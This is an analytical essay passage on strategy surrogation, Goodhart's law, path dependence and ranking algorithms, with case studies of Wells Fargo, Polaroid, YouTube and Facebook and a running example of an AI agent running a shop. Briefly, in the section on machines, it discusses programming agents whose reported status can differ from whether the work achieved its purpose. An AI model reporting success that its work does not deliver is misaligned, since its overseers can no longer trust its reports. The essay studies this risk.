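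### Sincere mistakes, bonuses and false figures

Suppose the retail chain decides to compete by winning loyal customers. Headquarters measures loyalty by the number of membership cards each branch issues and pays branch managers a bonus for every card. Three branches double the number of cards they issue within a year.

| Branch | What the manager does | What the manager believes | If headquarters ended the bonus |
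|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Signs up tourists who will never return | More cards mean more loyal customers | Would carry on |
| Faro | Signs up tourists who will never return | The cards mean little, but they pay | Would stop |
| Porto | Registers invented names | The figures are false | Would stop |

Only the Lisbon manager is surrogating. The Porto manager is gaming the measure, and the Faro manager has ordinary misaligned incentives, like the salespeople in IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, who may damage profits because their employer pays them for sales. Lisbon and Faro look identical in the chain's records, so surrogation is hard to prove from records alone. Some researchers use the word more loosely. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, allows that managers may surrogate consciously because they care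 only about the measure. The narrower sense, which requires a sincere mistake, is more useful because it identifies a problem that better incentives alone would not fix.

Goodhart's law is about the figures, regardless of what anyone believes. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the chain, the number of cards may once have predicted repeat purchases quite well, but all three managers weakened that link, each for a different reason.

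The link can weaken even when everyone is honest and clear-headed. Suppose the shop agent tries twenty window displays for a week each and keeps the one with the highest sales. If luck accounts for half of the variation in weekly sales, then on average about half of the winner's lead over the other displays is luck and will disappear when the agent uses that display again. This drop tends to be larger when the agent tries more displays.

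### The experiments

Choi and colleagues started from attribute substitution, a theory in psychology that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager might replace "Will this help our customer strategy?" with the easier "Will this raise the survey score?" They predicted that managers would be most likely to do this when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic objective, and less likely when it depended on several measures of the same objective. Two experiments supported the prediction.

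In a 2013 follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, the same researchers examined whether involving managers in the strategy itself reduces surrogation. Managers who helped choose the strategy surrogated less. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about it without choosing it did not have the same effect. Greed explains this result less easily than the earlier one, because helping to choose a strategy does not change what a bonus pays.

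Akinyele's experiment shows how easily a response to incentives can be mistaken for surrogation. In it, 80 online participants acted as the general manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose among nine ways to cut its chemical costs. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but bigger savings came with lower water quality. Half of the participants received a flat $5 and the other half received 20% of the savings. On a scale from one to nine, the flat-pay group chose 4.56 on average and the bonus group 6.98, a difference of about one standard deviation. Akinyele interprets this as surrogation. But participants who earned a fifth of the savings had a plain reason to pick a cheap option, and they may have done so while understanding exactly how it affected the water.

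Better evidence would come from people with no incentive to focus on a number. Bill Tayler told Voyles (2023), in *Making your numbers*, that later research had found that such people still did so once they understood that someone was collecting the number. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Tayler's group recorded brain activity while participants read phrases naming measures or strategies. Regions that are more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for the measures, and participants who made more mental effort substituted measures for strategies less. This fits the idea that a number is easier to keep in mind than a strategy, though a brain scan cannot show that anyone believed the two were the same.

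Attention to a performance measure can also help a firm. Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang ran a field experiment in a large retail chain, varying whether store managers saw a profit figure and whether their pay depended on it. Each change raised profits significantly, apparently by drawing managers' attention to the objective. Surrogation does the most harm when the measure is poor, but profit is very close to what a retailer wants, so a store manager who confused the figure with the goal would have done little harm.

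Researchers have also disagreed about whether an organization's culture matters. Akinyele told half of the participants that the city council was rigid and the other half that it was flexible, and their choices did not differ significantly (6.03 against 5.58). With 80 people, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, published in August 2026, reports a study of two cases in the medical devices industry in which a company's values and habits influenced how managers handled competing measures. A culture that managers have lived in for years may well affect them more than a paragraph of description. Neither a small, artificial experiment nor a study of two cases can settle the question.

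### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted lasting relationships with its customers and measured them by cross-selling, the number of its products each customer held. John Stumpf, the chief executive, pushed for eight products per customer, according to IMD's *Wells Fargo When Eight Wasn't Great*, and branch employees had daily targets. According to *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2013 that the bank had dismissed about 30 employees who had opened accounts or issued cards without customers' knowledge, in some cases by forging signatures.

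In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million. The bank admitted that employees had opened as many as 2 million unauthorized accounts over five years, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business case study. In 2017 a review of a longer period raised the count to 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts. The Federal Reserve later capped the bank's assets at about $2 trillion. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

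Michael Harris and Tayler used Wells Fargo as an example of surrogation in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2019. NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, a summary of their article, lists three conditions for surrogation: the strategy is fairly abstract, the measure is concrete, and the employee accepts the measure as a substitute, at least subconsciously. Wells Fargo clearly met the first two, because its strategy was to build lasting relationships and its measure was a count of products. On this reading, the bank tracked sales numbers so closely that they displaced the strategy they were meant to serve. Bonuses and quotas made this worse.

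A competing explanation is that employees were afraid and had bills to pay. The bank's own investigation, quoted in CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021), blamed a distorted sales culture and aggressive management that "created pressure on employees to sell unwanted or unneeded products to customers". This explains the branch employees' behavior better, because someone who forges a customer's signature can hardly believe that the customer wants a closer relationship with the bank.

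Surrogation is more plausible higher up in the bank, where people saw the figures but seldom met customers, though the evidence there is mixed. The SEC found that from 2012 to 2016 the bank promoted its cross-selling figures to investors although unused, unneeded or unauthorized accounts had inflated them. According to the Justice Department, senior leaders of the retail business knew about illegal practices and played them down to the board as individual misconduct. The board is therefore the group most likely to have sincerely mistaken the measure for the strategy, although newspaper coverage in 2013 could have alerted it to the problem.

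The board could not have found the fraud from the cross-selling figure alone. The bank had roughly 40 million retail customers, so 3.5 million accounts added less than a tenth of a product to the average customer's holdings. An employee who was one account short of the day's target could meet it by inventing one, which barely changed the average the bank used to judge its strategy.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to Harris and Tayler, blames leaders who take measurement too lightly and argues that at the best digital companies the measures are the strategy. The argument has some merit, since a bank that took measurement seriously would have counted the products its customers actually used. But it seems to assume that a company can find measures good enough to be its strategy, and Wells Fargo's leaders presumably thought they had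 found one.

### Giving a machine the measure

With a simple optimizing program, people replace the strategy with a performance measure when they write the objective, so the program never receives the strategy. For example, *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) notes that online advertisers typically optimize for clicks although they want conversions, such as purchases. Video platforms have done much the same with watch time.

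Suppose a program chooses between two advertisements for the shop and shows each to 10,000 people. The first gets 100 clicks, and 5% of those who click buy something, so it brings in five customers. The second promises more than the shop can deliver and gets 300 clicks, but only 1% of those who click buy something, so it brings in three. A program that maximizes clicks will choose the second, which triples clicks but reduces purchases by 40%, even though more clicks mean more purchases for either advertisement alone. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it can occur without deceit or confusion.

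*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, a 2026 paper, simulates eleven situations to determine when a measure can safely stand in for an outcome. The simulations start from the ideal case, in which an action affects the outcome only through the measure. In other cases, the action also affects the outcome directly, the measure matters more for some groups than for others, or the historical link between measure and outcome has drifted. The misleading advertisement does not fit the ideal case because it changes who clicks as well as how many do. A program that tests thousands of advertisements will tend to find ones like this because they score well.

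An agent built on a language model is in a position more like a manager's. The owner can tell it that the shop should win loyal customers and also show it a count of membership cards, so the agent could in principle confuse the strategy with the measure. Researchers could easily adapt the 2012 experiment to test this. They could give agents a strategy in words, tell some that one measure will decide their score and others that several will, and compare their decisions.

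Research on agents has mostly examined how far the visible result departs from the real one. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) separates the status a developer sees when a programming agent finishes from whether the work achieved its purpose. One run of the agent's work supplies the status, but establishing the outcome takes three more runs, using a hidden correct fix and an unrelated change. The design does not test whether agents confuse the two, but it shows that a person who reads only the status is missing information that takes extra work to get.

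*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a *Strategy Science* special issue, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the required reasoning is deepest. If so, firms will first delegate the decisions where a measure is most readily available to replace the strategy.

### People who see only the dashboard

The owner can surrogate even if the agent cannot. Suppose the agent sends a weekly chart of card sign-ups, which rise for a year. The owner, who has no time to visit the shop, starts telling friends that the customers are loyal. Like the Lisbon manager, the owner has mistaken sign-ups for loyalty, but at a greater distance from the customers.

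The evidence that people using AI let a measure replace the strategy, known as surrogation, is mostly indirect. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton warned that business software on phones, tablets and laptops encourages firms to show small sets of measures, which could make surrogation worse. The 2012 experiments support their warning, because people paid on one measure surrogated more than people paid on several. Anthropic may be more prone to surrogation than a shop that wants a profit, because its staff rely increasingly on summaries of their agents' work and its stated purpose is more abstract.

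Managers also seem to check AI less carefully. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* describes a working paper that surveyed more than 1,200 managers. They were 16% worse at spotting mistakes by AI agents and 44% more likely to rely on others to double-check the agents' work. This is evidence of carelessness, which is different from mistaking the measure for the strategy, because someone can skip the checks while knowing that the chart is incomplete. The two problems make each other worse, since an owner who checks less has fewer chances to discover that the chart is misleading.

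*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. It gathered lessons from people in industry who use short-term measures to predict long-term results. They were generally sceptical of complicated "black box" indexes, and lost trust in a measure if nobody could explain why it had changed. People who build measures for a living evidently don't easily mistake them for what they are meant to track. But their remedy was simpler measures, and a simple, concrete number may be the easiest kind for everyone else to confuse with a strategy.

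If a program works to raise clicks and its owner looks only at clicks, the stated goal no longer guides either of them. In the earlier notation, the realized strategy changes from f(G, O, E) to f(M, O, E), where M is the measure. This does not prove the strong form of the thesis, because leaders who choose M still influence the strategy, as Intel's leaders did through the margin-per-wafer rule.

### Do the remedies work on machines?

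Harris and Tayler recommend that firms use several measures, loosen the link between measures and pay, and have the people who carry out a strategy help formulate it. Wells Fargo now tracks several customer measures instead of emphasizing one.

A second measure helps a person remember that neither number is the strategy, but an optimizing program usually combines the measures into a single score. Suppose the advertising program earns one point per click and 20 per purchase. The first advertisement scores 200 and the misleading one 360, so the program still picks the misleading one. It would pick the first only if a purchase earned more than 100 points. Several measures therefore help a program only if someone sets the weights well, which requires knowing how much each measure matters to the strategy.

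If a program's only objective is the measure, there is no equivalent to loosening the link between the measure and pay, because without the measure the program has nothing to do. The owner of a language-model agent can instead describe the goal in words and leave out the numerical target. That may reduce the number's influence, but the agent will probably look for some way to tell whether it is succeeding, and may choose its own measure.

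Taking part in choosing the strategy is the remedy that delegation threatens most. In the 2013 experiment, managers who chose the strategy were less likely to treat the measure as the strategy itself, but deliberating about the strategy was not enough. If this carries over to AI delegation, an owner who chose to sell gifts to tourists would be more likely to notice that rising sales of phone cases are not part of that strategy. An owner who only read the agent's plan and commented on it would be less likely to notice, despite feeling involved.

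In a product innovation experiment, Wang, Cheng and Chang (2023), in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, found that a more flexible measurement system could also reduce surrogation. But if flexibility means letting an AI agent revise its own measures, the agent decides what counts as success. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show in a theoretical model that when a firm can measure one goal better than another, it may do best to appoint a manager who is biased toward the badly measured one. Writing such a bias into an agent's instructions is easier than finding a person who has it, but checking that the agent still acts on it after thousands of decisions is harder.

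The owner can also directly check a small sample of what the measure is meant to represent. Suppose customers never asked for 2% of a bank's new accounts. Phoning 100 new customers at random to ask whether they had requested their account would find at least one unrequested account about 87% of the time. The calls would take perhaps two days, and would work equally well whether a frightened employee or a program had opened the accounts.

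## Core rigidities and path dependence

An owner who phones a hundred customers may learn that the shop has been following the wrong strategy. The owner can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute. But by the time the owner learns this, the shop may have a two-year contract for phone accessories, a wall of display hooks that suit nothing else, and a weekend assistant who knows only chargers. Some of the shop's greatest strengths probably make it harder to change strategy.

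Dorothy Leonard, then publishing as Dorothy Leonard-Barton, introduced the term "core rigidity" in a 1992 article for a strength, built up by past commitments, that hinders a needed change. *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities* (Leonard, 2011) reprints the article, which examines how a firm's strengths affect its attempts to develop new products and processes. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, her evidence came from 20 projects at five firms: Ford, Chaparral Steel, Hewlett-Packard and two she did not name.

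Leonard divides a capability into skills, technical systems, managerial systems and values. Suppose the retail chain that became a food business now wants to sell jewellery.

| Part of the capability | What makes the chain good at food | What gets in the way of jewellery |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Staff can keep a lunchtime queue moving | Nobody can explain why a ring costs $400 |
| Technical systems | Software reorders sandwiches every night from the day's sales | The software treats anything unsold after three days as waste |
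| Managerial systems | Branch managers earn a bonus on the number of sales | A ring that takes forty minutes to sell counts the same as a sandwich |
| Values | Staff take pride in speed | They think a colleague who spends forty minutes with one customer is slacking |

Values are the easiest part to overlook. Hewlett-Packard's design engineers had more status than its marketing staff, which helped the company attract good engineers. When marketing staff tested an early DeskJet printer with shoppers in malls and proposed about two dozen changes, the engineers accepted five. They made most of the others only after going to the malls and hearing the same complaints themselves.

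These are observations of friction inside projects, so they can't show how often a core rigidity causes a firm to fail. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, criticize later researchers for treating core rigidities simply as the bad side of capabilities and paying little attention to the four parts.

Schreyögg and Kliesch-Eberl (2007), in *How Dynamic Can Organizational Capabilities Be?*, argue that keeping capabilities flexible to avoid this problem is close to a contradiction, because people credit a firm with a capability only if it can reliably repeat the same difficult thing. They prefer to let the firm keep repeating what works and have other people monitor whether it still suits the circumstances.

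### How a coach party can settle a strategy

Firms can acquire rigidities without anyone choosing them. Path dependence is a process in which early choices make the same choice more likely later, until alternatives are closed off. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled it mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), where people choose between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, a property he called increasing returns. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

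Spending within a firm can work the same way. Suppose the shop agent has $1,000 a month to spend on either mugs or scarves, and gets better at selling a product the more it sells. The first $1,000 spent on either product earns a profit of $200. Each additional $1,000 spent on mugs earns $20 more than the previous $1,000 spent on them, while for scarves the increase is $30. Scarves are the better business, but neither the owner nor the agent knows this yet.

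The agent tries selling mugs for a month and scarves for a month. During the mug month, a coach party sheltering from the rain adds $60 to the profit, so the records show $260 for mugs and $200 for scarves. After that, the agent spends each month's $1,000 on the line with the higher average profit so far. Mugs earn $220 the next month, which lowers their average to $240. The agent will keep choosing mugs as long as their average stays above $200, because the record for scarves can't improve while the shop isn't selling any.

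| Months spent on mugs so far | Next month's profit from mugs | Next month's profit from scarves | Months before a switch to scarves pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $240 | $230 | 3 |
| 5 | $300 | $230 | 15 |
| 8 | $360 | $230 | 27 |
| 11 | $420 | $230 | 39 |

After *m* months of mugs, scarves would at first earn 20*m* − 30 dollars a month less than mugs. The gap narrows by $10 a month, so a switch to scarves would take 4*m* − 5 months to make up its early losses. Each extra month of mugs therefore adds four months to that time. If the coach party had come a month earlier or later, when the shop was selling scarves, the agent would have chosen scarves for good.

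A longer trial might not have helped. After three months of each, mugs would have averaged $240 and scarves $230, because the average would still have included the coach party. An agent that looked only at the latest month would have seen $240 for mugs and $260 for scarves, and picked scarves. Arthur wrote in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small events "are not always averaged away".

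Economists disagree about how often this leads to bad results. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985 as an inferior layout that survived because typists had learned it and firms had bought it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor, and that if one had been worth the cost of switching, somebody could have made money by helping people switch. Their argument fits the shop quite well. After eleven months of selling mugs, and with two years left on the lease, the shop would lose money by switching to scarves, so keeping mugs is now the right decision. The shop made its expensive mistake in the third month, when the difference between mugs and scarves was $10.

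### The three phases of a path

Management writers often use "path dependence" to mean only that history matters, which is true of everything. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, wanted a narrower, testable meaning, and divided the process into three phases.

In the preformation phase, people have a wide choice, although the firm's habits already influence them, and they can't foresee what a decision will lead to. The formation phase begins when a decision sets off a self-reinforcing process. One pattern becomes more common and the alternatives become harder to choose. In the lock-in phase, the pattern is more or less fixed, and newcomers adopt it too. The coach party's visit ended the shop's preformation phase, and after two months of mugs the shop was well into the formation phase.

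Sydow and colleagues name four mechanisms that can drive the middle phase. Following a rule becomes more useful when everyone else follows it. Activities that fit together, like the sandwich supplier and the early opening hours, are worth more as a set. People get better with practice. They also tend to adopt what they expect others to adopt, to avoid ending up on the losing side.

Without such a mechanism, in their view, a firm may be stubborn or slow but it isn't path dependent. A manager who keeps funding a project that has failed from the start is protecting a reputation, whereas path dependence typically begins with a long period of success. Their theory also leaves more room for choice than Arthur's, because managers can give orders and people can interpret a routine in different ways. They describe lock-in inside a firm as a corridor that still allows some movement.

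### Polaroid, newspapers and Intel after 1987

Polaroid sold its cameras cheaply and made its money on instant film. By 1989 it was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging, and by 1992 it had a working prototype of a digital camera that took much sharper pictures than most rivals' cameras could. But it did not launch a digital camera until 1996, when some forty other firms were selling them, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

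Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, attribute much of Polaroid's delay to senior managers' certainty that customers wanted printed photographs and that the profit was in film. One participant recalled executives asking why they should accept a 38% margin on a camera when film earned 70%. Polaroid therefore built technical skill in digital imaging without learning to develop and sell electronic goods quickly.

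Sydow and colleagues cite Polaroid as a case of well-practised routines that people could not abandon even after they recognized the need to. Polaroid is poor evidence that whoever runs operations makes the strategy, because its senior managers kept the company on its existing course after its researchers had moved on.

Inertia is also an easy diagnosis after a company has failed. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) re-examines the best-known example, in which Kodak supposedly underestimated digital technology. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, and the company explored the technology for decades. Film was exceptionally profitable, and a film manufacturer could have fully foreseen the shift to digital and still found no business as profitable to move into.

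Clark Gilbert's 2005 newspaper study also helps separate what leaders can change from what they can't. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarizes his distinction between resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, and routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use it. The sense of threat that freed up money at the newspapers also led managers to centralize control and experiment less, and many of their websites largely reproduced the printed paper. Gilbert studied only eight newspapers, and the later research that ESCP reports set out to replicate his work and extend it to other settings.

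Gilbert's distinction matters for delegation because owners mostly control budgets, while the operator controls routines. An owner who gives the agent another $5,000 to attract new customers may only get more of what the shop already sells.

Intel's later history shows that a strategy set at the top can also lock a company in. Intel had left memory chips through its own allocation rules, but from 1987 to 1998 Andrew Grove ran it with a single clear strategy based on processors for personal computers. Annual sales grew from $1.9 billion to $26.3 billion. Burgelman's 2002 study of those years found that Intel and the PC market had shaped each other so much that the company's strategy became increasingly tied to that market. Four attempts to develop new businesses showed the resulting inertia, which Burgelman called co-evolutionary lock-in. *Strategic Consequences of Co-evolutionary Lock-In*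 develops the idea by relating it to induced and autonomous initiatives. Lock-in is therefore not a sign that operations have made the strategy, since it constrains whoever is in charge.

### The price of changing one's mind

The chain's sandwich cabinets show how a delegated choice can constrain the board later. When the Lisbon manager chose them, cabinets and a jewellery display each cost $30,000 and were expected to earn $9,000 a year. Suppose that two years later the board finds that jewellery would earn $12,000. With those figures at the start, the board would readily have chosen jewellery. Now it would have to spend another $30,000 per shop to gain an extra $3,000 a year, which would take ten years to pay back, and the food supplier's contract has three years to run.

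Finance textbooks tell managers to ignore sunk costs, meaning money they have spent and can't recover. The board can follow that advice and still keep the sandwiches, because dropping them would cost another $30,000. It has as much formal authority to drop them as it ever had, but a branch manager and a regional manager made using that authority more expensive before the board had heard of the idea.

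An agent makes commitments like this in its ordinary work, such as signing a supplier for a year to get a discount or connecting the till to the supplier's ordering system. It also collects data only on the goods it has chosen to stock. Each commitment is probably sensible and too small to ask the owner about. Outsourcing provides a human precedent. Augustin (2010), in *Unlocking path dependencies in Business Process Outsourcing decision making*, studied 21 cases in which companies had handed a business process to a contractor, and found signs of path dependence in what they did when the contract ended and they were in principle free to choose again.

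### Skills that lapse

A skill can lapse without any formal agreement, so an owner may not notice this commitment. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators of an automated plant must take over when something goes wrong, but automation deprives them of the practice they need to do it well.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. Something else may explain part of the drop, because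 the two periods covered different patients and there was no comparison group of doctors who had never used the system. But a fall of a fifth in so short a time is hard to dismiss among doctors who had done thousands of examinations.

Newcomers may fail to acquire the skill at all. In a randomized experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who worked with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

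Both studies measured skill at a task, not the ability to choose a strategy. Linking the two is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since a person who has stopped buying stock will find it harder to judge whether the shop should buy something else.

For a firm, the larger loss probably comes from people leaving. If the chain hands purchasing to an agent and stops replacing its twelve buyers, a fifth of whom leave each year, it will have about four left after five years. It could hire buyers from a competitor, unless its competitors have done the same.

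### Are agents easier to replace than departments?

Software agents should make much of this easier. When a department has bought sandwiches for ten years, its staff have careers, friendships and pride tied to it, and closing it means severance pay and months of argument. Burgelman and Grove found that even Intel's top managers were emotionally attached to memory chips. By contrast, a company can switch an agent to a different model within a day, and a new instruction reaches every copy at once.

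The theory of path dependence partly supports this. Sydow and colleagues think that a path based on shared rules is easier to leave than one based on learning, because people can agree to change a rule, while skill at the old activity doesn't transfer to the new one. Agents follow new rules readily, so the chain could switch sixty shop agents to a new bonus scheme or opening time overnight, which it could not do with sixty managers.

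But much of the history is outside the agent. Suppose the owner replaces the mug-selling agent after eleven months and gives its successor the shop's records, which show that mugs earned an average of about $305 a month and scarves earned $200 in a single month. Any sensible successor would keep selling mugs. The owner could withhold the records, but they are the shop's best information about its customers, and the supplier's contract and the customers would still be there.

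Past decisions can also have too little influence on an agent. The agent in Anthropic's trial shop announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days. An agent like that won't develop a core rigidity, but it also won't develop much of a capability by Schreyögg and Kliesch-Eberl's standard, which requires doing the same thing reliably.

According to Sydow and colleagues, an organization can break a path only if it regains at least one alternative better than what it does now. Inexpensive AI agents can help with this. The owner could ask a second agent, without access to the sales records, to plan the shop from scratch and then work out what switching to that plan would cost. It may still be best to keep selling mugs, but the owner will at least know what switching to scarves would cost. The exercise is most useful in the first few months, when the owner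 has the least reason to think of it.

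## Recommendation algorithms and the content strategy of platforms

The shop and its agent are invented, but companies handed one kind of operational decision to programs well over a decade ago. Each time someone opens Facebook, YouTube or TikTok, a program chooses which posts or videos appear and in what order. Staff could review only a tiny sample of the results. Over a few years, though, the rankings determine things that a media company's executives would normally decide, such as whether the platform mainly carries family news, political arguments or short comic videos.

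### How a ranking program works

The program first gathers candidates, meaning everything it could show this person now. On Facebook these were once mostly posts from friends and from accounts the person followed. Today they also include videos by strangers, drawn from a pool of millions. For each candidate, the program predicts what the person would do on seeing it, such as click, comment, share or keep watching, from what that person and similar people did before. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into a score:

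score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted chance or amount of one action, and each *w* is the number of points that action is worth. Further rules remove banned material and spread out posts by the same account before the highest-scoring posts go to the top of the screen. The program learns the *p*'s from data, including whatever the person does next, while people at the company decide what the *w*'s should reward.

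Suppose a video site chooses one of three videos to show each visitor. A click is worth one point, and each expected minute of watching is worth *w* points.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank with a misleading picture | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 10% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Recording of a long video game session | 6% | 25 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

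If only clicks count, the prank gets the slot, and a million visitors produce 400,000 views and 400,000 minutes of watching. If a minute is worth half a point (*w* = 0.5), the game session gets the slot, and the same visitors produce 60,000 views and 1.5 million minutes. Views fall by 85% while watching time almost quadruples. The game session replaces the prank when *w* passes about 0.31. The repair lesson does not get the slot at any weight, although it may be the most useful of the three.

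The creators adjust more slowly. Say the site has 100 of them, of whom 60 make pranks, 30 make repair lessons and 10 record games. Each month after the change, a tenth of the remaining prank and repair creators switch to games because their kind of video no longer appears. A year later, about 75 of the 100 record games. If the executives then decide that the site should be known for its repair lessons, only about eight creators will still be making them.

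The predictions can also partly confirm themselves. People tend to click on whatever is at the top, and those clicks may raise the program's estimate of the post's appeal. To separate the effect of position from the appeal of the posts, *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment with 585 people, rotated the same posts from the discussion site Reddit through different positions and hid the vote and comment counts from some participants. A platform's ordinary records don't include such rotation unless its engineers add it.

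### YouTube and watch time

YouTube made much the same change as the invented site. Its suggestions used to favor videos that attracted clicks, and YouTube conceded in a 2012 post to creators that this had rewarded eye-catching thumbnails over videos that people kept watching. In March 2012, it began to favor videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched next. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that YouTube extended the rule to search later that year.

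YouTube's daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Sources disagree about whether total watch time also fell. YouTube wrote that it rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had dropped, even though the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A 20% drop in views, with each view 17% longer, would mean about 7% less viewing, which fits Softpedia's report better. But the figures may not cover the same weeks, and time on the site includes time spent searching.

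Watch time then rose by 50% a year and by 2015 had passed 500 million hours a day, a source familiar with the matter told Business Insider. The company's leaders had set a target of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, as the investor John Doerr describes in *Measure What Matters* (2018), and they reached it that autumn. In 2012 people were watching about 4 billion hours a month, or some 130 million a day, so the target required a seven- or eightfold increase.

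All of this was deliberate. The executives announced the objective, gave their reasons and accepted a sharp fall in the figure that creators watched most closely. Their post said they wanted YouTube to become the most important media in more people's lives, and compared this ambition with the several hours a day that households spent on television. It also argued that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier". This comes close to surrogation, because people also watch things that don't make them happier.

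The executives had much less say over what creators did next. Some shortened their videos to raise completion rates, and others lengthened theirs to increase watch time. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire and advised them to keep making videos their audiences loved.

In 2016 the company revised the recommendation program's objective again, to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares and the like and dislike buttons, a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019). By 2019 it was adding "quality watch time" and talking about rewarding responsible content, after misconduct by some creators had hurt the others. So executives did watch the results and step in, though usually after the results had become embarrassing.

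### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive watching was worse for people's well-being than interacting, and said he expected the time they spent on Facebook to fall. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 point to another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually leave.

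Facebook assigned points to "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Four significant comments from people quarrelling under a post therefore earned more points than 100 likes. Multipliers then adjusted the score for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

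To inform these numbers, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive, according to internal documents described by KVIA, an American television station. People said that who responded mattered more to them than the type of response. That result supports the multipliers for friends better than it supports a thirtyfold gap between a like and a comment.

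The change worked by the company's measures. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook daily mostly rose in tests. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his company's videos and its articles on animals and self-care were not. He cited a post mocking white people that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have carried as much weight as 480,000 likes.

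Political parties also adapted to Facebook's algorithm. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed this to the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks but used what worked. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), the same document said Polish parties described a "social civil war" online.

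These complaints come from people who may have had reasons to blame the algorithm. Politicians could use it to excuse their own hostility, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have raised tempers anyway. The political parties' account is more believable because similar complaints came from Taiwan and India, and because Facebook's own data scientists reached the same view. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and warned in a memo that the effects on politics and news were "an increasing liability".

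The leaders' response to this information is the best evidence of how far they chose the result. Data scientists traced part of the problem to a feature called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced the feature for civic and health topics in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that this cut the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions. In that decision, the measure counted for more than the healthier conversations it was meant to represent.

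### From friends to strangers

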